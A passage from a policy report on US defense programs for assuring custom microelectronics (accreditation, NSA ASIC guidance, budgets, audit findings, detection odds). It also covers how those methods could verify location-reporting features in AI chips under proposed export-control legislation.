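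NSA's first guides were for FPGAs. Its Level 2 guide and its Level 3 guide, *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), each cover ten threats, and the two lists are largely the same. They include counterfeits, compromised design software and changes to the design of a whole FPGA family. A higher level therefore seems to require stronger countermeasures more than it adds threats.

### Accredited suppliers as one route among several

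Instruction 5200.50, which took effect on 27 June 2025, made evidence-based assurance part of DoD's permanent policy. It lets the head of a military department or defense agency meet the need for chips in one or more of three ways:

- buying from accredited trusted suppliers
- using evidence-based assurance
- using another risk-based method, which the head must approve after considering the factors in the older Instruction 5200.44

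For custom chips, the instruction still directs these officials to use accredited suppliers "when available", in accordance with the older instruction. The other routes therefore matter most when no accredited supplier can make the chip, which is normally the case for leading-edge designs.

The instruction also treats accreditation as a kind of evidence. When a program assesses a chip, it should consider how the program manages design blocks from other companies, what security features the chip has, how the chip performed in testing, what precautions the program took against counterfeits and whether it used an accredited supplier. The definition of an accredited supplier now refers to evidence-based assurance of the integrity of the supplier's people and processes. In 2020 an internal document said DoD was phasing out accreditation. By 2025 the Defense Microelectronics Activity, which runs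 accreditation, was also responsible for writing the procedures and criteria for evidence-based assurance.

In other respects the policy is looser than the 2021 draft. DoD no longer asks every program for a numerical risk analysis, and the instruction does not mention JFAC or require an outside evaluation. The instruction also limits NSA's role to tools and analysis related to its work on codes. Dropping the numbers may be sensible, given how uncertain some of them would be. But the instruction sets no minimum amount of evidence, so two programs could reach different decisions from the same data about the same chip. An outside evaluator would have made such differences easier to spot.

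### The guidance of August 2026

For several years after NSA defined the levels, it had detailed guides for FPGAs but none for ASICs. On 25 August 2026, it published a catalog of threats to ASICs and a set of practices for Level 1, according to its web page *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. The catalog sorts the threats into 18 categories, according to *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, an IC News summary credited to NSA. NSA plans two more reports for the higher levels. For the guidance, it drew on public examples and on JFAC specialists in chip design, hardware security, wafer manufacture and supply chains.

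Rambus, a company that sells security designs for chips, has published the most detailed summary. It describes Level 1 as covering ASICs in systems whose failure could meaningfully reduce a government capability but would leave essential operations available. Program offices and their contractors are still responsible for identifying the threats they face, and they then choose from several countermeasures in the guidance to suit their chip.

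#### From design to testing

The guidance covers threats involving the chip's requirements, design software, bought-in design blocks, the data a foundry supplies about its process, the release of the final layout for manufacture, wafer production, testing, packaging and the manuals that come with the chip. Accrediting a single foundry could not address all of these threats.

Most of the measures Rambus names apply to the design stage. Designers, for example, should work in a protected computing environment where each person can open or change only certain files. Teams should keep design files in controlled storage, set criteria that each file must meet before they accept it, and plan their tests in advance. These controls could stop an engineer from slipping a circuit into the layout. They also help protect the masks, because a mask maker reproduces whatever is in the file.

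Rambus does not name specific checks on masks or wafers, but methods that DoD has already tried suggest some. A program could compare the mask maker's data with the approved layout, count wafers at every handover and take apart a few chips that it picked itself. It could also have its own staff inspect the finished masks, and keep some test inputs secret from the foundry so that a trojan's designer could not prepare for them. The foundry would have to allow visitors and share data that it normally keeps private.

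#### When only part of the chain is accredited

The guidance does not replace accreditation. According to Rambus, programs must still use accredited processes unless they request a waiver, though NSA and JFAC recognize that such processes may not be available. Unless accredited suppliers perform every step, a program should use additional validation to find and reduce the risks in the other steps.

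If a commercial foundry makes the wafers and accredited companies do everything else, the program would learn more from comparing a sample of the foundry's chips with the layout than from repeating the mask maker's checks. Using accreditation to decide which steps to check is better than treating it as all or nothing, provided that somebody identifies every step outside the accredited chain. A foundry might subcontract some of its work without the program knowing.

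#### What falls outside

The guidance mainly covers packages that contain a single chip, according to Rambus. Packages with several chips, side by side or stacked, are outside its primary scope, although parts of it may still apply to them. The guidance also excludes firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic operations, and any other software that runs on the chip, and it generally leaves confidentiality to other security rules. The summary from IC News does not mention these limits. Rambus has a commercial interest in the subject, since it goes on to argue that packages with several chips need more attention to security, but it has little obvious reason to misstate what the guidance covers.

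Both exclusions would matter for an AI chip. Leading AI processors usually share a package with stacks of memory, and some join two or more processor chips. Checking one of those chips could reveal nothing about its connections to the rest of the package. Firmware might also control when a location-reporting circuit is switched on and which queries it answers. Someone could then stop the circuit from responding by changing the firmware, even if the circuit matched its layout.

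## What the programs cost, covered and caught

DoD's public budgets don't give a single cost for making sure that a chip matches its design. They combine that work with buying chips, running factories and developing new manufacturing methods, and DoD has moved some of it between budget lines over the years. The figures also describe different stages of spending: what DoD requests from Congress, what Congress enacts, and contract ceilings, which limit how much the government may order. Even the "actuals" in a budget show how much DoD had authority to commit, which can differ from what it paid suppliers that year.

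### Reading the budgets

Accreditation was cheap at first by DoD's standards. DMEA had $33.3 million for its Trusted Foundry project in fiscal 2013 and $34.7 million in 2014, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support (DMEA)* (2014). NSA shared the cost of the main foundry contract, so the government as a whole spent more. By fiscal 2016 DMEA had taken over NSA's part and had $49.2 million, including $10 million that Congress added for a study of FPGAs. For 2018 it requested $86.7 million, during a wider expansion that included access to GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre plant. The 2016 and 2018 figures come from the Defense Logistics Agency's *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support (DMEA)* (2017).

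Meanwhile, the Office of the Secretary of Defense opened its own budget line, also called Trusted Foundry, which mostly funded alternatives to accreditation. It had $69 million in fiscal 2017, according to the office's *Trusted Foundry* (2017). In 2018 the office moved this work into a new program, Trusted and Assured Microelectronics. It requested $83.6 million for the program's main budget line, according to its *Trusted and Assured Microelectronics* (2017).

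The new program's funding grew quickly. HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics*, a commercial compilation of budget data, puts the main budget line at $147.5 million in 2018 and $517.4 million in 2019. For 2022, DoD requested $509.2 million, a figure calculated from MeriTalk's *Senate FY2022 Approps Bill Sets Aside Cyber, AI, Microchip Funding*, which reports that a Senate bill added $230 million to bring the line to $739.2 million. HigherGov lists the final amount as $682.1 million. The American Institute of Physics gives the 2022 request as $623 million, apparently because it counts all of the program's budget lines together.

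The fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the program's main line by 71%, from $549.2 million enacted in 2026 to $156.7 million, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). A second, smaller line would fall from $132.8 million to $51.2 million. The tables don't give reasons, so the cut could mean that DoD has finished some of the work, given it up, or moved it to another budget. The work could have moved to an Air Force line for secure leading-edge manufacturing, for which DoD requested $105 million in 2026, according to HigherGov's *Microelectronics Secure Enclave*.

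In September 2023 GlobalFoundries (2023) announced a ten-year contract with a ceiling of $3.1 billion. The initial award was $17.3 million. The contract was the third of its kind for the company's trusted foundry business, which began at IBM. In October 2020 the Department of Defense announced $197.2 million in awards to develop commercial chip design, manufacturing and packaging for military use. DARPA's three main SHIELD contracts totaled $23.2 million.

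DMEA also runs a small factory for chips that companies no longer make. The National Academies cite a 2020 audit in which DoD's Inspector General found that DMEA had spent $32.4 million maintaining the factory between January 2014 and July 2019. The factory produced five batches of wafers in that time.

| When | Item | Amount | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2013 | DMEA's Trusted Foundry project | $33.3 million | Completed year | Defense Logistics Agency |
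| January 2014 to July 2019 | DMEA's own factory | $32.4 million | Spent | National Academies |
| January 2015 | DARPA's main SHIELD contracts | $23.2 million | Contract awards | Defense One |
| Fiscal 2016 | DMEA's Trusted Foundry project | $49.2 million | Completed year | Defense Logistics Agency |
| Fiscal 2017 | Secretary's Trusted Foundry line | $69.0 million | Budget for year in progress | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
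| Fiscal 2018 | DMEA's Trusted Foundry project | $86.7 million | Request | Defense Logistics Agency |
| October 2020 | Commercial design, manufacturing and packaging | $197.2 million | Contract awards | Department of Defense |
| Fiscal 2022 | Trusted and Assured Microelectronics, main line | $509.2 million | Request | MeriTalk |
| Fiscal 2022 | Trusted and Assured Microelectronics, main line | $682.1 million | Completed year | HigherGov |
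| September 2023 | GlobalFoundries contract | $17.3 million | Initial award | GlobalFoundries |
| 2023 to 2033 | GlobalFoundries contract | $3.1 billion | Ceiling | GlobalFoundries |
| Fiscal 2026 | Trusted and Assured Microelectronics, main line | $549.2 million | Enacted | Department of War |
| Fiscal 2027 | Trusted and Assured Microelectronics, main line | $156.7 million | Request | Department of War |

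Adding up these rows would count some money twice. For example, the 2020 awards probably came from the Trusted and Assured budget, and DMEA may pay for some orders under the GlobalFoundries contract from its own budget line.

### The price of assurance

Most of this money bought chips or access to factories. Under its contract, GlobalFoundries provides design libraries, prototypes and finished wafers, which DoD would have to buy from some foundry even if it did not fear tampering. The company does not disclose how much its security measures add to the price. The Trusted and Assured program pays for assurance, but also for access to American foundries, advanced packaging and chips that withstand radiation. The 2022 request included $104 million for one project on radiation-hardened chips. These chips are essential in satellites, but hardening a chip does not show that its circuits match the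 layout.

The Secretary's 2017 budget line is clearer because it divides the $69 million into three projects. One received $19.2 million to improve how JFAC's laboratories examine chips and to develop standards for trustworthy parts. Another received $47.8 million for research, much of it on getting trustworthy chips from untrusted factories. The remaining $2 million was for secure photomasks. If the research counts as spending on factory access, checking chips took up a little over a quarter of the total.

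In the mask project, DoD planned to secure one production step for far less than the cost of a chip factory. It would equip an existing commercial mask maker with a secret-level production line for chips down to 14 nanometres, so that weapons programs could send trusted masks to foundries outside the accredited system. DoD budgeted $7.2 million for the equipment under a separate program, in addition to the $2 million for support and staffing.

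Government budgets also leave out what accredited companies spend on their own security. The National Academies found that DoD's orders often bring in too little revenue to justify the effort of qualifying. A low cost to the government may therefore mean that suppliers are absorbing part of the expense, and they can leave the program.

### How much the programs covered

GAO found that DMEA accredited 14 new sources in fiscal 2013 and that the total had reached 64 suppliers by August 2014. The National Academies reported that a September 2023 list contained about 80 accredited facilities. Comparing the two totals may overstate the program's growth, because one supplier can have several facilities.

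Only 16 of the 80 facilities made wafers. The others provided services such as design, packaging and testing. Many of the 16 were the only accredited source of what they made. The most advanced process on the list was GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre line, but weapons programs had so far gained only limited access to it.

The accredited system supplies about 2% of DoD's chips. The National Academies take this figure from a 2021 news article and do not explain the calculation, so it is best read as a rough estimate. In Breaking Defense's *DoD Seeks $2.3B to Bolster Chip Making* (2021), Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, likewise describes the program's output as a small percentage of the chips DoD uses. The rule on custom parts could cover somewhat more than 2% of chips, because some custom chips come from unaccredited suppliers under exceptions. But the National Academies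 are clear that the great majority of DoD's chips are commercial parts rather than custom ones.

Accredited suppliers look more important when purchases are measured in dollars. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) found that DoD bought $1.3 billion of microcircuits in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. DMEA officials told GAO that they had bought over $400 million of these, about 31%, from accredited suppliers. The two percentages can both be right, because custom chips cost more than ordinary ones and the $1.3 billion excludes the far larger number of chips that arrive inside radios, vehicles and aircraft.

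#### Commercial parts

DoD often does not know where its commercial chips come from. The government's main purchasing database lists the United States as the place of manufacture for nearly all of the $1.3 billion. Yet DoD estimates that 88% of the world's microelectronics production and 98% of its assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas. The database records the origin of the finished product but not of its components, so a radio assembled in Ohio from Taiwanese chips can count as American.

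GAO's account of the F-35 fighter shows how hard this gap is to fill. DoD began a special effort in 2020 to trace the aircraft's suppliers. By April 2025 it knew the country of origin for the first two tiers of suppliers behind 30,000 of about 40,000 parts. Officials estimated that they had this information for less than 10% of the suppliers of components and raw materials further down the chain. One reason is that contracts do not require suppliers to provide it. GAO recommended that DoD test such a requirement, and DoD agreed.

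DoD cannot accredit or visit a factory it cannot identify. It could still take apart one of the factory's chips, but for a commercial part it would usually have no layout to compare with the result.

### What turned up

The best-documented problem is counterfeiting. When DARPA launched SHIELD in February 2014, it cited more than one million suspect parts in two years. That figure came from a Senate committee inquiry published in May 2012, so it covers an earlier period than the announcement implies. The parts were suspect rather than confirmed counterfeits, and without the total number of parts that DoD bought, the figure is a poor measure of how common the problem was. It still shows that false parts were entering the defense supply chain on a large scale. Most of the trade presumably involved commercial and obsolete parts sold through distributors, which accreditation of custom chips could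 not have stopped.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a foundry adding a hidden circuit to a chip for a US weapon. In fiscal 2016, DoD's laboratories supported assessments of parts that law enforcement had seized or that had failed in the field, according to the Secretary's budget document, which does not report the findings. The document also lists a higher probability of detecting malicious insertions as a measure of the project's success, but gives no starting value or target.

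Audits do not fill the gap, because they have mostly examined other questions. In 2020, the Inspector General examined the use of DMEA's factory. In 2022, it examined missed deadlines and said it had not assessed whether accreditation or its proposed replacement worked. GAO has concentrated on access to suppliers and on records of where parts come from. Auditors did not plant altered chips in the supply chain in any of this work to see whether anyone noticed.

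The National Academies describe long delays in a billion-dollar Air Force project to develop jam-resistant satellite navigation equipment. Engineers designed the custom chip quickly, but the project then spent years on the administrative steps needed to use one of two American manufacturers, GlobalFoundries or Intel. Neither was making the most advanced chips in the world. The National Academies do not separate the effect of security rules from that of other procedures, so it is unclear how much of the delay accreditation caused. Still, the case is evidence against the argument that accreditation saves time by making later reviews unnecessary.

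#### What secrecy may hide

The public record is probably incomplete. DoD judged some unclassified information in GAO's April 2015 report on trusted suppliers too sensitive to release. In 2021 the Air Force asked for $885 million to stock up on critical chips before their production lines closed, and AIP reports that the details were classified.

DoD would have good reasons to conceal a confirmed trojan. An announcement would tell the attacker that the method had failed and might reveal how the laboratory found it. Investigators might also prefer to watch the people responsible. But officials seeking money for chip security would have had a strong reason to publicize a case, and leaks are common in large programs. Secrecy could also hide good news, such as high detection rates in DARPA's tests. Outsiders therefore can't assume either way whether attacks have happened.

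### Why a clean record may prove little

A clean result is more reassuring when the check was more likely to catch tampering. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has tampered with a chip design. Out of 1,000 such designs, 100 would be altered and 900 would be sound. Suppose also that the check never raises a false alarm. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones.

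A check that catches 20% of alterations would find 20 of the 100 altered designs. The other 80 would pass, along with the 900 sound ones. A design that passes would therefore still have an 80 in 980 chance of being altered, or about 8%, which is only slightly below the 10% chance before the check.

A check that catches 90% of alterations would leave only 10 altered designs among the 910 that pass, so the chance that a passing design is altered falls to about 1%. If nobody checks, the chance stays at 10%, no matter how many years pass without a reported problem. If the initial chance of alteration is *p* and the check catches a share *d* of alterations, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

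A long series of clean results can be more informative than a single one, even if each check is weak. If 10% of designs were altered and a laboratory examined 100 unrelated designs, the chance of finding nothing would be about 13% with the weak check and less than one in 10,000 with the strong check. A hundred clean results would therefore be decent evidence that tampering is rarer than 10%, but only if the laboratory actually examined the designs and its failures are independent. If it always misses a certain kind of trojan, a hundred clean results are no better evidence than one that the designs are free of that kind.

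Glum observed that no known malicious part has come from an accredited supplier in more than 15 years. The value of that observation depends on how many accredited chips anyone took apart, and how well. DMEA's budgets show that it was developing the ability to reverse-engineer custom chips from at least 2013, but they do not give the number of chips it examined or its success rate.

#### Did accreditation prevent the attacks?

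Supporters of accreditation have another, quite plausible explanation for the clean record, which is that accreditation kept attackers away. A foreign intelligence service that wants to alter a chip at an accredited plant has to recruit someone with a clearance or get someone through the background check, and it risks losing that agent. It could look for an easier route through a commercial supplier instead.

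If this is right, the buyer should start with less suspicion of accredited chips. If accreditation cuts that suspicion from 10% to 1%, a clean result from the weak check lowers it to about 0.8%, slightly better than the strong check achieved for an unaccredited chip. But nearly all of that confidence comes from assuming that accreditation deters attackers, not from the check.

The clean record can't show whether the assumption is true. DoD could test it by examining large random samples of accredited and unaccredited chips equally thoroughly, though both samples might come back clean if attacks were rare everywhere. It could also pay a red team to try to get an altered design through an accredited plant and publish how often the team succeeded, which would at least measure how hard the attack is. DoD does not appear to have published either kind of study.

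Deterrence might also only redirect attackers to commercial parts. The 2% of chips inside the accreditation system would then be safer, but some of the other 98% would become more attractive targets.

### Many designs in small numbers, or a few designs in millions

DoD does not publish how many custom chips it buys, but its spending gives some idea. The $400 million DMEA spent with accredited suppliers over five years is about $80 million a year. That would buy 80,000 chips a year at an average price of $1,000, or 800,000 at $100. Defense contractors also buy custom chips themselves, so the true number could be considerably higher. Defense makes up less than 0.1% of the world chip market, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's budget documents.

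Chipmakers now produce millions of AI accelerators (the large chips that train and run AI systems) each year. No complete public count exists, so this section assumes a round figure of 10 million a year.

Ten million accelerators would be 125 times DoD's volume if its chips cost $1,000 each (80,000 chips), and 12.5 times if they cost $100 each (800,000 chips). The gap in value is wider. At $30,000 each, 10 million accelerators would cost $300 billion, while DMEA's $80 million a year would buy fewer than 2,700.

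DoD needs many different chips in small quantities, while commercial plants make a few designs in very large quantities. Some kinds of checking cost the same however many copies of a design the factory makes, so they cost more per chip for DoD.

Analyzing the threats to a design, comparing its masks with the approved layout and taking apart a first sample are done once per design, however many chips are made. Suppose this work costs $5 million per design. If DoD's 80,000 chips came from 100 designs, with 800 copies of each, the work would add $6,250 to the cost of every chip. If the 10 million accelerators came from 20 designs, it would add $10 per chip. The total cost would also be lower for the accelerators, at $100 million compared with $500 million for DoD's chips.

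Large batches also make it easier to sacrifice chips for examination. To have a 95% chance of catching an alteration present in 1% of the chips, a laboratory would have to destroy about 250 chips from a batch of 800, but only 299 from a batch of 500,000. Those 299 accelerators would cost $9 million, or $18 for each chip in the batch. Finding enough microscope time to examine them would be much harder than paying for them.

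Clearances, guarded premises and annual reviews are fixed costs for each factory, so they add less to the cost of each chip at a busy plant. DMEA's factory cost about $6.5 million for each batch of wafers it produced, although the National Academies suggest that this may be a modest price if it keeps an important older weapon working. A handful of leading-edge plants make the world's AI accelerators, so the security costs would be small per chip. Lost output could be a larger expense if security rules slowed a plant down or kept some of its engineers away.

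The total cost of recording each chip's identity, attaching a tag and checking the chip again once it is in use grows with the number of chips sold. Registering 10 million accelerators a year at $10 each would cost $100 million, or about 0.03% of their price. Labor is a tighter limit, since checking each year's chips once, at one minute per chip, would take more than 80 person-years.

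## Applying the methods to a civilian rule on AI chips

A government could require every AI chip sold or exported from its territory to contain a governance feature, and could cite DoD's programs as evidence that it can enforce the rule. That argument has four premises:

1. The regulator can obtain the reference design.
2. It can vet the manufacturer or compel it to cooperate.
3. It can examine enough chips to judge the rest.
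4. If a chip contains the required circuit, the feature works.

DoD's experience somewhat supports the first three premises and counts against the fourth. But DoD was looking for a different kind of problem, in chips it had ordered for itself.

### What Congress has proposed

Pending US legislation would not require a new circuit. The main bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to prevent the smuggling of AI chips to China. The version introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in chips for export. A House committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act* (2025).

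*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which would attach the bill to the annual defense legislation, sets out a more flexible scheme. Commerce could accept on-site audits, statements from a reliable company that it still controls its chips, or timed signals that use software or firmware. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require physical hardware changes for location checks, or to impose duties on companies that only fabricate chips. Commerce would have to consult the Secretary of Defense, but the text doesn't mention accreditation or any other DoD chip program. It comes closest in a list of possible research topics, which includes databases of "trust and assurance data practices".

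In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put the act in the final defense bill with minimal changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet published or passed the final text. If the act keeps its June form, Commerce will be able to check where exported chips are without checking what the factory put in them.

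Even this lighter approach met opposition. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replied that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, although they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia has since announced that it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict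 guidelines attached*.

This makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible. It is weaker evidence of how well tracking would work against an owner trying to defeat it, because most of the software's current users have had no reason to try.

Other critics find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are optional and "periodic" rather than random, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

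### A missing circuit is easier to find than an added one

DoD is mostly concerned that someone has added an unknown circuit, which an examiner would have to search the whole chip to find. A regulator needs to know whether a required circuit is missing, disconnected or disabled, so an examiner can go straight to that circuit's location in the layout.

Imaging only the required circuit takes much less time than imaging the whole chip. A microscope that records 10 million pixels a second would take about 18 months to image a whole accelerator. If the required circuit occupies one square millimetre, imaging that area on every layer would take about 17 hours. Tracing the circuit's connections might triple the area, which would bring the total to about two days, plus sample preparation.

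Electrical testing also becomes much more useful because a location circuit, unlike a dormant trojan, has a known function. A chip without a valid key can't respond correctly to a fresh query, so the regulator could query every chip before sale without damaging any.

A designer could still evade the rule by including the complete location circuit and adding a tiny fuse elsewhere on the chip that disconnects it when the owner enters a secret code. The part the examiner inspects would look right, and the chip would answer every query until the owner entered the code. The fuse is a hidden malicious addition, so the regulator would have the same problem as DoD. Knowing where to look helps an examiner catch crude omissions, but it helps much less against a designer who expects the inspection.

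### Getting the design from the company under inspection

DoD can usually obtain the layout of a custom chip that it or its contractor ordered, but it usually can't obtain the layout of a commercial part. A regulator could obtain layouts of commercial chips too by refusing to approve a chip until the designer submits its layout.

The designer of a leading AI chip would object that the layout is among its most valuable secrets. The regulator could ask for only the layout of the governance circuit and its immediate connections, but it would then have no reference for the rest of the chip, where the fuse might be. Examiners could instead work on the designer's premises and take no copies away. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes neutral third-party verifiers and ways to share data confidentially.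 Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce demand information from designers and manufacturers, but only what it needs to keep a record of exported chips, which probably does not include a full layout.

A bigger difficulty is that the layout would come from a company that may want to evade the rule. If the designer put the fuse in the layout it submitted, every chip would match its reference design, so the regulator would have to search the design itself for hidden functions. DARPA's TRUST program also worked on this problem, but its first-year detection target was lower for custom designs than for chips from an untrusted foundry.

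### Leverage over the manufacturer

DoD never had enough business to persuade leading-edge chipmakers to accept its rules. Design & Reuse's *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, written when DoD relied on the old IBM plants, reported that the government hoped to have access to leading-edge processes at several factories by 2019. In September 2023, the most advanced accredited process was still GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre line.

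A regulator that can block sales or exports has much more leverage, because a chip designer that loses permission to export can lose a large part of its revenue. The designer can pass the regulator's conditions on to its foundry by contract. This could work even when the foundry is abroad, although auditors would need the foundry's agreement and probably the local government's.

This leverage has limits. If customers can buy similar chips from a country without the rule, the government may hesitate to enforce it. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and if existing export powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips. Companies can also fight a rule before it becomes law. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House support, to strip a different chip bill from the defense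 legislation.

A regulator can use leverage to get an auditor into the factory, but that doesn't ensure that the factory's staff will be honest. Security clearances are impractical for a leading-edge plant's international workforce, so the regulator would probably have to rely more on records it could check, such as the number of mask sets and wafers the plant made, and on chips picked by the regulator's own staff.

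### When nobody in the chain wants the feature

DoD uses the chips it buys, which gives it an advantage that a regulator may lack. If a radio's encryption chip fails, the soldier using the radio complains, the contractor wants to know why, and the foundry risks losing a customer. DoD's evidence-based approach also benefits from these commercial interests, because it relies on data that chip companies collect for their own purposes.

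A foundry's quality data would reveal a badly printed location circuit, which the foundry would treat as a defect, but not one that the designer had deliberately made easy to turn off. The designer might do this to please customers, and the foundry would be making what the designer ordered. An owner who discovered that the feature didn't work might be glad. DoD's methods generally assume that at least one company in the chain wants to find the fault, but here all three could have a reason to keep quiet.

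Some chipmakers and cloud companies may have little reason to cheat. A large chipmaker has far more to lose from a ban than from including a small circuit, and an ordinary cloud company may not care whether its chips report their location. Hiding a bypass in the design could also involve several engineers, any of whom could report it. The Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Huizenga's amendment would make a breach of its rules a violation of export control law, so an engineer who reported a disabled feature might qualify for a similar reward. Secrecy rules would make such a public reward harder to offer at DoD's suppliers.

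Owners are a greater worry than designers or foundries because they have the chips for years after production. DoD wants the chips in its own weapons to stay intact, but a smuggler with a large stock of AI chips has plenty of time to attack the feature and can practise on any he is willing to break.

### Present but not working

The fourth premise is false as it stands. An examiner may find the right circuit in the right place, but the circuit does nothing if its power supply is off or if the firmware is set to ignore queries. Even a circuit that works as designed may fail to enforce the rule, for example if an owner can copy its secret key to another machine.

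TRUST looked for changes to a circuit, and DoD's August 2026 guidance on custom chips does not cover firmware. Neither provides much evidence about whether a security feature can withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. One reason it gives is that leading outside experts do not appear to have tested most high-performance chips, including AI chips, by attacking them before release. It adds that correcting a flawed feature could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. A weapons program that finds a flaw in a custom chip would usually have far fewer to replace.

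A feature could also stop working later. A dishonest designer could make a few wires in the location circuit slightly too narrow, so that the circuit works for a year and then fails in a way that looks accidental.

The regulator would then have to decide what a chip should do when its feature fails. Owners could evade the rule by breaking the feature if the chip keeps running, but if it shuts down, an honest owner could lose a $30,000 chip to an ordinary fault. To the owner, a shutdown circuit is also much like a trojan, except that the designer has disclosed it. Huizenga's amendment avoids the problem by stating that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch.

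### Putting the feature on a separate chip

Several research groups have proposed governance features that go well beyond the current bill. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper whose authors include researchers from RAND and Oxford, discusses secure location reporting and trustworthy measurements of how much computing a customer has done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a second chip that checks how the first is used and can enforce rules on that use.

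A separate processor could avoid one of DoD's main difficulties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that it needs much less performance than the AI chip. An older factory could therefore probably make it, and GlobalFoundries' accredited 12-nanometre line might be good enough. NDIA (2017) suggested a similar approach for defense products. It concluded that the most demanding designs could not feasibly use only trusted chips, so it proposed to "wrap & monitor" the untrusted ones.

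Securing existing chips would also be quicker than replacing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time needed to replace most of the older stock.

But the guarantee processor is useful only if the AI chip can't work properly without it. Otherwise an owner could open the enclosure, take out the AI chip and mount it on an ordinary board. The part of the AI chip that prevents it from working alone would still come from a leading-edge factory outside the accredited system, so the regulator would still need to do some inspection at that factory, though less.

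### How many chips to examine

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the best detailed plan for overseeing production. The plan includes security cameras and resident inspectors at the factories, independent testing of every guarantee processor, and extensive testing of about one finished device in 1,000. Many of its measures, including background checks and secure shipping, resemble DoD's, but the paper's discussion of production oversight cites none of the US defense programs.

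Aarne and Petrie calculate that if someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, a random sample of one in every 1,000 devices would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised device. With 10,000 compromised devices, the chance would be over 99.9%. Random sampling is therefore better at catching someone who wants to equip a large data center than someone who needs a few dozen chips.

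Cost would force the regulator to use its most thorough tests on fewer chips. If factories make 10 million accelerators a year, a sample of one in 1,000 is 10,000 chips. Aarne and Petrie would allow detailed imaging of only some of the sample. If the regulator imaged a tenth of those chips, the chance of imaging at least one of the 1,000 compromised devices would fall to about 10%.

Imaging a one-square-millimetre circuit in each of those 1,000 chips would take one microscope nearly two years, so a laboratory with several microscopes could do it. Imaging each whole chip would take one microscope about 1,500 years in total. These times exclude preparation and analysis, and the odds assume that an examiner always recognizes a compromised chip.

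### One scheme, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell 500,000 accelerators of a new design, each with a location circuit. The foundry will make half of the chips with each of two mask sets. The regulator approves the design, audits the factory, examines a few chips from each mask set and registers every unit.

The first step should show that the feature would work if the foundry built it correctly. Engineers study the circuit, its firmware and its connections to the rest of the chip, and outside experts try to defeat the feature. The regulator then keeps a secure copy of the approved layout. TRUST's work on designs is only weak evidence that people can search for hidden functions, because no scores have been published. NSA's guidance is useful for protecting design files, but it assumes that the program office wants the design to work as stated.

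The audit connects the approved layout to the finished chips. Inspectors compare the mask data with the layout, allowing for the foundry's routine adjustments, and count the masks, wafers and chips. DoD's accreditation program is the best evidence for this step, because DoD has kept such records for custom chips for about two decades. DoD's plan for a secure line at a commercial mask maker also suggests that a regulator could supervise mask production without taking over the whole plant.

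For the third step, the regulator picks five chips at random from each mask set and images the location circuit and its connections. At two days each, the ten chips would need about three weeks of microscope time. If a mask set lacked the circuit, a competent examiner would see this in any one of its five chips. The evidence that laboratories can recover circuits from finished chips comes from TRUST and IRIS. Five chips would be too few to reliably detect a change that did not come from the masks. If such a change affected 1% of the batch, the sample would include no altered chips about 95% of the time.

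Finally, the regulator queries every chip and records its identity, mask set and first owner in a register. The query shows that the feature works on that day, and the register lets a later inspector link the chip to the earlier findings. SHIELD showed that a small circuit can prove its identity to a server. It also showed that companies may not adopt such a system voluntarily, but under this rule they would have to adopt it to sell their chips.

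The steps protect against different kinds of cheating. Suppose the foundry secretly makes a third mask set without the circuit and uses it to make chips at night. The design review would find nothing wrong, and the laboratory would never see those chips. The auditors might notice the extra wafers. If they didn't, the cheating would be detected only if an inspector later found the chips in a data center and saw that they were missing from the register.

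If the designer instead hid a fuse in the approved layout, the masks would match the layout, the ten samples would match the masks, and all 500,000 chips would answer their first query. If the design review missed the fuse, the regulator probably wouldn't discover it until owners used it and their chips stopped answering. Regular queries would reveal this within days, but the chips could be anywhere by then.

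## Applying the methods to a treaty between rival states

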